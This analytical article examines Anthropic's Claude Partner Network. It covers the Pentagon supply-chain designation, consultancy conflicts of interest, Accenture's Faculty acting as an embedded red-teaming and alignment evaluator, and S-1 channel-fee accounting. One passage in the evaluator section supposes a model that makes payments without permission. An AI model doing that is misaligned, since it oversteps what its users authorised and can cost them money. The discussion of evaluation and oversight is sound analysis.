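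The appeals court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon on national security. Its judges disagreed about whether a company has to intend harm to be a supply chain risk. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic could restrict how its product worked, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law to deal with hostile and deceptive acts. CCIA worries that, under the majority's reading, a supplier could become a security risk by openly enforcing its licence terms. CCIA has an interest in the question because it represents companies that write such terms, but Henderson raised the same concern.

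One valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work, so the restriction still stood after the September ruling. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was then weighing its options, and the dispute may continue.

The designation does not affect most partners' clients, including the insurer. MeriTalk reported in the spring that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. Corfield told CRN in March that most of Anthropic's customers were unaffected and that partners were "still showing up as they were before". Microsoft, Google and Amazon publicly supported their customers' continued use of Claude.

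Separating the two kinds of work can be difficult. A manufacturer might sell 30% of its aircraft parts to the Pentagon and the rest to airlines, and use one inventory system for both. If its programmers maintain that system with Claude Code, they may be using Claude for Pentagon work. An integrator could split the system in two, but giving all the programmers a different tool would be cheaper. Anthropic could then also lose the 70% of the work that the designation doesn't cover.

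### Nineteen days without two models

The second restriction affected many more customers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most advanced models. Every customer lost access to both that evening, according to *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin. The models returned on 1 July, Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

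Suppose the insurer receives 100 water damage claims a day and sends the hardest 20 to Fable 5. Over 19 days, about 380 claims would have to be handled another way. The integrator could switch them to an older Claude model, since the order named only two models. But it had tested the system with Fable 5, and another model might read a policy exclusion differently or send the payment software an answer in the wrong format. Until the integrator had repeated the tests on last year's claims, the safest choice would be to have people handle all 380.

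Buying Claude through Amazon or Google wouldn't have helped, because a second cloud distributor protects a customer if the first one's computers fail, but not if the model is unavailable everywhere. The insurer needs an alternative model that it has already tested, or enough claims handlers to manage without one.

### Working with several vendors

Large consultancies protect themselves by working with Anthropic's competitors too. Patrick Pugh of PwC told Millward that the firm had "tremendous go-to-market relationships with both" Anthropic and OpenAI. Accenture named OpenAI one of its primary AI partners and planned to give tens of thousands of its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, according to TechInformed. Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) reports that Accenture expected its work with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir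 to more than double, while its total revenue would rise by only 3% to 5%.

This protects the consultancy more than its clients. If Claude became unavailable, Accenture could move some consultants to OpenAI projects within weeks, but the insurer would still have a claims system designed around Claude. To be protected too, the insurer would have to pay the integrator to test a second model, keep it ready, and repeat the tests whenever either vendor changed its model.

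A small partner is less able to protect itself against dependence on Anthropic. A firm of 15 people that has certified 10 of them on Claude can't easily build an equally good OpenAI team. The network also gives it a reason not to try, because only Claude certifications and Claude projects count towards its tiers.

### Can a partner give neutral advice?

If the insurer asks its integrator which model to buy, the integrator has reasons to recommend Claude: its staff know Claude, it may receive money from Anthropic, and the project may help it reach a higher tier. For example, a firm with 14 customers in production needs one more to meet that part of the Preferred requirements, and a project on OpenAI's model would not count.

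Anthropic's support could influence which model an integrator recommends, even if the support is small compared with the integrator's fee. Suppose it is worth $30,000, or 2% of a $1.5 million fee. No sensible firm would risk its reputation for that by recommending a model that doesn't work. But if two models would both work, the integrator earns the fee either way, and the $30,000 could decide which one it recommends.

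An adviser may also favour Claude without intending to. Trace3, which helps clients control their AI spending, offers a service called "Your Path to Claude with Trace3" that assesses where Claude would create the most value in a client's business. This is useful to a client that has already chosen Claude, but it can't show whether another model would be cheaper. Trace3 also has its own goals in the network, and its chief technology officer, Tony Olzak, told CRN that it was "hurtling toward a very aggressive progression" through Anthropic's programme.

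The best argument for PwC's approach is that a consultancy working with both Anthropic and OpenAI has less reason to favour either. But it still isn't fully neutral, because both vendors want it to sell AI, and neither gains if it advises the insurer to use a free downloadable model, buy ordinary software or leave the claims process alone.

In a meeting about which model to buy, the insurer also needs to know who is speaking for the vendor. That conflicts with Pugh's hope that clients will be "not quite sure" who works for PwC and who works for its technology partner. Pugh did say that this way of working depends on "clarity of role", but the roles have to be clear to the client as well. Ode is more open about its link to the vendor, because its name includes the vendor's.

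A consultancy's disclosure duties depend largely on its contract with the client, local law and any professional rules that apply to it. The network's public directory shows a firm's tier and certified staff but not how much Anthropic has paid it.

The insurer can ask for the rest before it signs. The contract could require the integrator to list any commission, trial funding, marketing money or tier credit it would receive for the project from Anthropic or anyone else. The insurer could also ask for a trial of two models on the same 500 old claims. If Claude got 480 right and a rival got 475 at half the price, managers could decide whether five more correct claims were worth the extra cost. An integrator that tested only Claude would report 96% accuracy, and the insurer would not learn about the cheaper option.

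### Accenture as evaluator

Accenture's interest in Claude became a public issue on 18 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find their weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and test the safeguards against misuse. It will also assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

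Embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. An outside tester usually gets a finished model and a few weeks to test it, while an embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, talk to the people building it and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. This is a forecast of each company's own spending, not a payment from Anthropic to Accenture, but Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. Anthropic is paying because neither source exists yet.

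Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, a Global Premier partner, and a co-investor with Anthropic in a centre that designs new Claude products. Suppose Faculty's evaluators discover that a new model sometimes makes payments without permission, just as Accenture's consultants are about to sell a bank a project that uses the model. Publishing the finding could cost Accenture the sale, even though it could save the bank from a much larger loss.

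The evaluators will also learn things such as when Anthropic will release its next model and what that model does badly. Accenture's sales teams could use that information, and so could its staff who work with OpenAI. The arrangement therefore needs a strict barrier between Faculty's evaluators and the rest of Accenture.

Accounting has faced a similar conflict. Since 2002, US law has barred firms that audit a public company from also selling it many kinds of consulting, because an auditor may go easy on a valuable client. No such law covers AI evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

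The same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, proposed conditions for evaluators in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The paper says evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate. It doesn't name Accenture, but Accenture clearly doesn't meet that condition. It also says evaluators should control what they publish and keep their funding after an unflattering report.

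Anthropic's case for Accenture is that the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. This is an advantage, since a laboratory researcher may never have seen a model connected to a bank's payment system. But Accenture gained that knowledge by selling AI projects, so relying on it also means accepting a conflict of interest.

Accenture's size may help, because it could lose the evaluation work without much harm, whereas a small non-profit might have to close if its main funder left. Accenture had revenue of $18 billion in one quarter, and at that rate $1 billion over five years is about 0.3% of its revenue. It could also move its programmers to OpenAI's tools if relations with Anthropic broke down, though that would be expensive.

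Anthropic also works with evaluators other than Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that the non-profit METR had begun to receive employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, another non-profit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Using several evaluators makes it harder for one firm's mistakes or loyalties to go unnoticed. In the same update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how well its programmers could work without Claude Code.

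The critics also have potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. He cites Page Hedley, who signed the letter as head of the standards group Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Some signatories also work for METR and SecureBio, which do the same kind of work as Accenture and might benefit from a rule that excluded it. These concerns are fair, but having once worked for an AI company is a weaker conflict than currently running a business that sells its products.

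Independence also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and published its conclusions in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. Accenture will need at least the same right, because its readers will have more reason to wonder what it left out.

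## How large is $100 million beside Anthropic's other payments and rivals' funds?

Whether Anthropic's money can influence a partner's advice depends partly on the amount. Anthropic committed $100 million to the Claude Partner Network for 2026. In the first six months of that year, it paid about $2.7 billion in fees to "channel partners", which include both consultancies and cloud companies. Nearly all of that probably went to cloud companies for selling Claude, so the total is a poor guide to what a consultancy can expect.

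### Where the $2.7 billion comes from

In its S-1, Anthropic combines sales, marketing and partnerships into a single expense. Haranas quotes these figures from it:

| Period | Total expense | Rise from a year earlier | Rise in fees to channel partners | Rise in marketing and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $568 million | $525 million | $341 million | $170 million |
| First half of 2026 | $3.17 billion | $3.05 billion | $2.7 billion | $273 million |

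The $3.05 billion increase is $3.17 billion minus the $120 million that Anthropic spent in the first half of 2025. Haranas gives the increase as $3.2 billion, but the 2,540% growth rate in the same article fits $3.05 billion.

The article's headline gives $2.7 billion as the total that Anthropic paid to channel partners, but in the S-1 it is the increase from a year earlier. Anthropic's whole expense in this category was only $120 million then, so the fees for the first half of 2026 must have been between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion.

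The article also says, more misleadingly, that the $3.17 billion leaves out Anthropic's spending on cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. It does leave out the $8.95 billion cost of computing, which Anthropic reports separately. But the cloud companies also keep part of the price when they sell Claude, and Futurum Group explains that Anthropic counts their share as a sales and marketing cost. A reader who missed this might think that consultancies had received the $2.7 billion.

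When the insurer uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic therefore records Amazon's charge for computers under computing costs and Amazon's commission under sales, marketing and partnerships. Neither payment goes to the integrator that built the claims system or comes out of the $100 million fund.

### What the cloud companies keep

According to 龙, Reuters found in the confidential prospectus that about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales had passed through Amazon and Google. Reuters calculated that the two companies had kept about $351 million of that, or 16 cents of each dollar.

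Other channel partners therefore received very little, at most $33 million between them in 2025. Anthropic's fees to all channel partners rose by $341 million that year. They were at most $43 million in 2024, because that was the total for sales, marketing and partnerships. The 2025 fees were thus at most $384 million, and Amazon and Google received at least 91% of them.

The 2026 figures don't fit a commission of 16 cents per dollar. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Total revenue was $16.286 billion, so cloud sales were about $7.8 billion. A 16-cent commission on those sales would have been about $1.25 billion, less than half of the $2.7 billion in fees that Anthropic paid.

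The most likely explanation is that the commission rose to about 35 cents per dollar. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Amazon received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through its platform. Gross profit here is what remains of the price after Anthropic pays to run Claude on Amazon's computers.

Under an arrangement like that, Amazon's commission rises when Claude becomes cheaper to run, even if the customer's price and the contract stay the same. If running Claude costs $68 for every $100 of sales, the gross profit is $32 and Amazon gets $16. If the cost falls to $30, the gross profit is $70 and Amazon gets $35.

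Anthropic's S-1 supports this explanation. In a passage Haranas quotes, Anthropic warns that its sales, marketing and partnerships expenses may vary with "the cost to deliver our intelligence service". The cost of running a model wouldn't normally affect a sales expense, but it would if the commission were a share of the profit.

Anthropic's computing costs have also fallen sharply relative to its revenue. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they were about 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from twice revenue a year earlier. These costs include developing new models, so they don't show the cost of serving one customer, but the drop makes a higher profit on each sale plausible.

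Anthropic might instead have paid much more to other firms, such as resellers and consultancies that refer customers. If the cloud companies still took 16 cents per dollar, the other firms must have received about $1.45 billion in six months, more than 40 times the most they could have received in all of 2025. They may well have received some of the fees, but probably not that much.

The 35-cent estimate is an average, and the terms may differ between cloud companies. The Information's report on profit sharing was about Amazon. Anthropic also says in the S-1 that the terms of its distribution arrangements can change, so new contracts could explain part of the increase.

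Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected fees this high. In February, PYMNTS reported a forecast that the cloud companies would receive $1.9 billion as their share of 2026 sales, about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. Actual fees passed that amount by the end of June and came to about a sixth of revenue.

### Why Anthropic pays so much for distribution

Cloud companies accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. According to 龙, Anthropic argues in the prospectus that these companies' large sales networks give it a reach that no single organisation could easily copy.

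The arrangement also gives the cloud companies a lot of power over Anthropic. They can see its prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warns that this could affect how much computing capacity they give it and how actively they promote Claude. They collect customers' payments for it too, and at the end of 2025, 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic was due to come through Amazon and Google.

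Amazon also profits from Claude as an investor, having put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes. Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the price set for the stock market listing. Both companies also sell their own AI models. If Google's terms are like Amazon's, it earns a $35 commission on every $100 of Claude sales, but it keeps all the profit when the customer chooses its Gemini model instead.

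These commissions give Anthropic a reason to help partners sell Claude directly. Suppose the insurer spends $1 million a year on Claude. If it buys through Amazon, Amazon keeps about $350,000. If it buys directly, Anthropic could give the integrator $100,000 for a trial and still keep about $250,000 more in the first year than it would through Amazon, assuming its other costs were the same.

In practice, they wouldn't be quite the same. Anthropic would have to send the invoices, negotiate its own contract with the insurer and perhaps pay a salesperson. An insurer that trusts Amazon might also refuse to buy any other way, in which case Anthropic would get either 65% of the sale or nothing.

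### Two ways to count the same sale

Anthropic counts the full price of a cloud sale as revenue, which is called gross reporting. Under net reporting, it would count only its own share. The table shows how each method treats a $100 sale if the commission is $35 and running Claude costs $30.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $65 |
| Commission, recorded as an expense | $35 | None |
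| Cost of running Claude | $30 | $30 |
| Left for Anthropic | $35 | $35 |

Anthropic ends up with the same amount either way, but gross reporting makes the company look larger. Net reporting makes it look more profitable, because $35 is 54% of $65 but only 35% of $100.

Accounting rules don't let a company choose whichever method it prefers. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the method depends largely on who is the "principal" in the sale and who is the "agent". The principal controls the service and is responsible for providing it, while the agent arranges the sale for someone else. A hotel that sells a room through a booking website is usually the principal, so it reports the full price of the room and treats the website's commission as a cost.

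OpenAI objects to how Anthropic applies these rules. According to 龙, Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and employees that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards and counts as the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. Its role as the legal seller on Amazon's Bedrock supports that argument.

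OpenAI is right that the difference is large, at least for 2026. If Anthropic had subtracted all its channel fees, its revenue for the first half of the year would have been about $13.6 billion instead of $16.3 billion, or 17% less. For 2025, subtracting the $351 million would have reduced revenue by only 8%. But "inflated" suggests that Anthropic did something improper, and a principal normally reports the full price. The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners such as Microsoft.

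The choice of accounting method also explains why CRN could report a $2.7 billion figure. Under net reporting, the cloud companies' commissions wouldn't appear as an expense, and Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnerships costs for the half-year would have been less than $500 million. The $100 million fund would then have looked like a substantial part of the budget.

### Is $100 million a lot for Anthropic?

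The $100 million fund is very small compared with Anthropic's current revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so the fund for the whole year equals around 13 hours of revenue. In the same quarter, Anthropic recorded $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations, which is 20 times the size of the fund.

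Anthropic could easily afford a larger commitment than $100 million. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). However, it will need most of that money for computing. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year.

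The fund was more significant when Anthropic announced it in March, before the company's rapid growth made the amount seem small. In 2025, Anthropic had spent about $217 million on sales, marketing and partnerships, excluding the cloud companies' commissions. The new programme, at $100 million a year, was almost half that amount.

A small fund can still be useful if it pays for things that customers are reluctant to pay for. Corfield's description of the three pots of money suggested that they held at least $60 million in total, which would fund 600 trials at $100,000 each. If one trial in five led to a customer spending $1 million a year, Anthropic would gain $120 million in yearly revenue, before the cost of running Claude and any commissions. The success rate is invented, but the example shows why the fund's results matter more than its share of Anthropic's revenue.

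The comparison with Anthropic's revenue hardly matters to a partner. A $50,000 payment for a trial could pay for an experienced engineer for a few months at a 15-person consultancy, but would make little difference to Accenture. The fund could therefore affect a small firm's choice of model much more than a large firm's, even if the large firm received more money.

### Has Anthropic spent the money?

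The $100 million in the S-1 is a commitment, not an amount spent. In the passage Haranas quotes, Anthropic describes "committing an initial $100 million in 2026" to partner training, technical certification and joint market development, but doesn't say how much will go to each.

The expense figures don't show how much Anthropic spent on the partner network either. Increases in channel fees and in marketing and advertising explain all but about $77 million of the $3.05 billion rise in the first half of 2026. The remainder could include spending on the partner network, unrelated costs, or both. Because Anthropic rounded the $2.7 billion figure, the remainder could be anywhere from about $27 million to $127 million.

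The fund's costs may also be spread across several parts of the accounts. A joint advertising campaign would probably count as marketing. The salary of an engineer who helps partners would fall under Anthropic's personnel costs, which Franzen puts at $3.15 billion for the half-year. If Anthropic lets a partner test Claude for free, the main cost is computing.

Payments to large consultancies are harder to classify, because firms such as Accenture are customers as well as partners. US accounting rules generally treat a payment to a customer as a discount on what the customer buys, unless the seller gets a separate service in return. If Anthropic paid Accenture $1 million for a joint event, it might record a marketing expense, but if it received nothing specific for the money, it might have to subtract the payment from its revenue.

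CRN asked Anthropic for details of its channel spending when the S-1 came out, but the company did not respond before the article appeared. Anthropic could answer most of the questions by disclosing how much it has paid partners directly, how much of that went to the ten largest firms, and how much it has spent on its own courses and staff.

### Comparing the fund with rivals' money

In June 2023, Amazon's cloud division committed $100 million, the same amount as Anthropic, to its Generative AI Innovation Center, which connects customers with Amazon's own AI scientists and engineers. It committed another $100 million in July 2025. The two companies' programmes differ in how long the money has to last and in what it pays for.

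Anthropic's $100 million is for one year. If Amazon's first $100 million lasted until its second commitment about two years later, Amazon was spending roughly $50 million a year. Much of Amazon's programme consists of its own experts' time, whereas Anthropic promised to give a significant part of its fund directly to partners. A consultancy can spend cash on whatever a project needs. Help from a vendor's engineer may be worth just as much on a technically difficult project, but it won't pay the consultancy's own staff.

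Many technology companies also support partners with credits, which work like gift cards for the company's own products. Credits usually cost the vendor less than their face value. If running Claude costs Anthropic $30 for every $100 of sales, $100,000 in Claude credits costs it $30,000. The credits are worth the full $100,000 to an integrator that would have bought that much usage anyway, but far less to one that needs $10,000 of usage and three more engineers.

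A rival could announce a fund three times as large as Anthropic's without giving up any more money. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also work with consultancies, and the size of any fund they announce is hard to judge without knowing how long the fund lasts and what share partners receive in cash.

Sacra describes a multi-year, $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the data company Snowflake that combines access to Claude with joint sales to large organisations. That is twice the size of the partner fund, but the amount appears to be the value of a commercial agreement rather than money that consultancies can apply for.

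Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, so their funds may support Anthropic's sales as well as compete with them. If the insurer's claims project would bring Amazon $350,000 a year in commissions, Amazon has its own reason to help pay for the trial. The integrator might then get support from both Amazon and Anthropic for the same project, and OpenAI would have to compete with their combined offer.

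The integrator should therefore compare the offers for a particular project. Suppose Anthropic offers $40,000 in cash for the insurer's trial, while a rival offers $90,000 in credits and two weeks of an engineer's time. If the trial needs only $5,000 of model usage, most of the credits are useless, and the rival's offer is better only if the engineer's two weeks are worth more than about $35,000.
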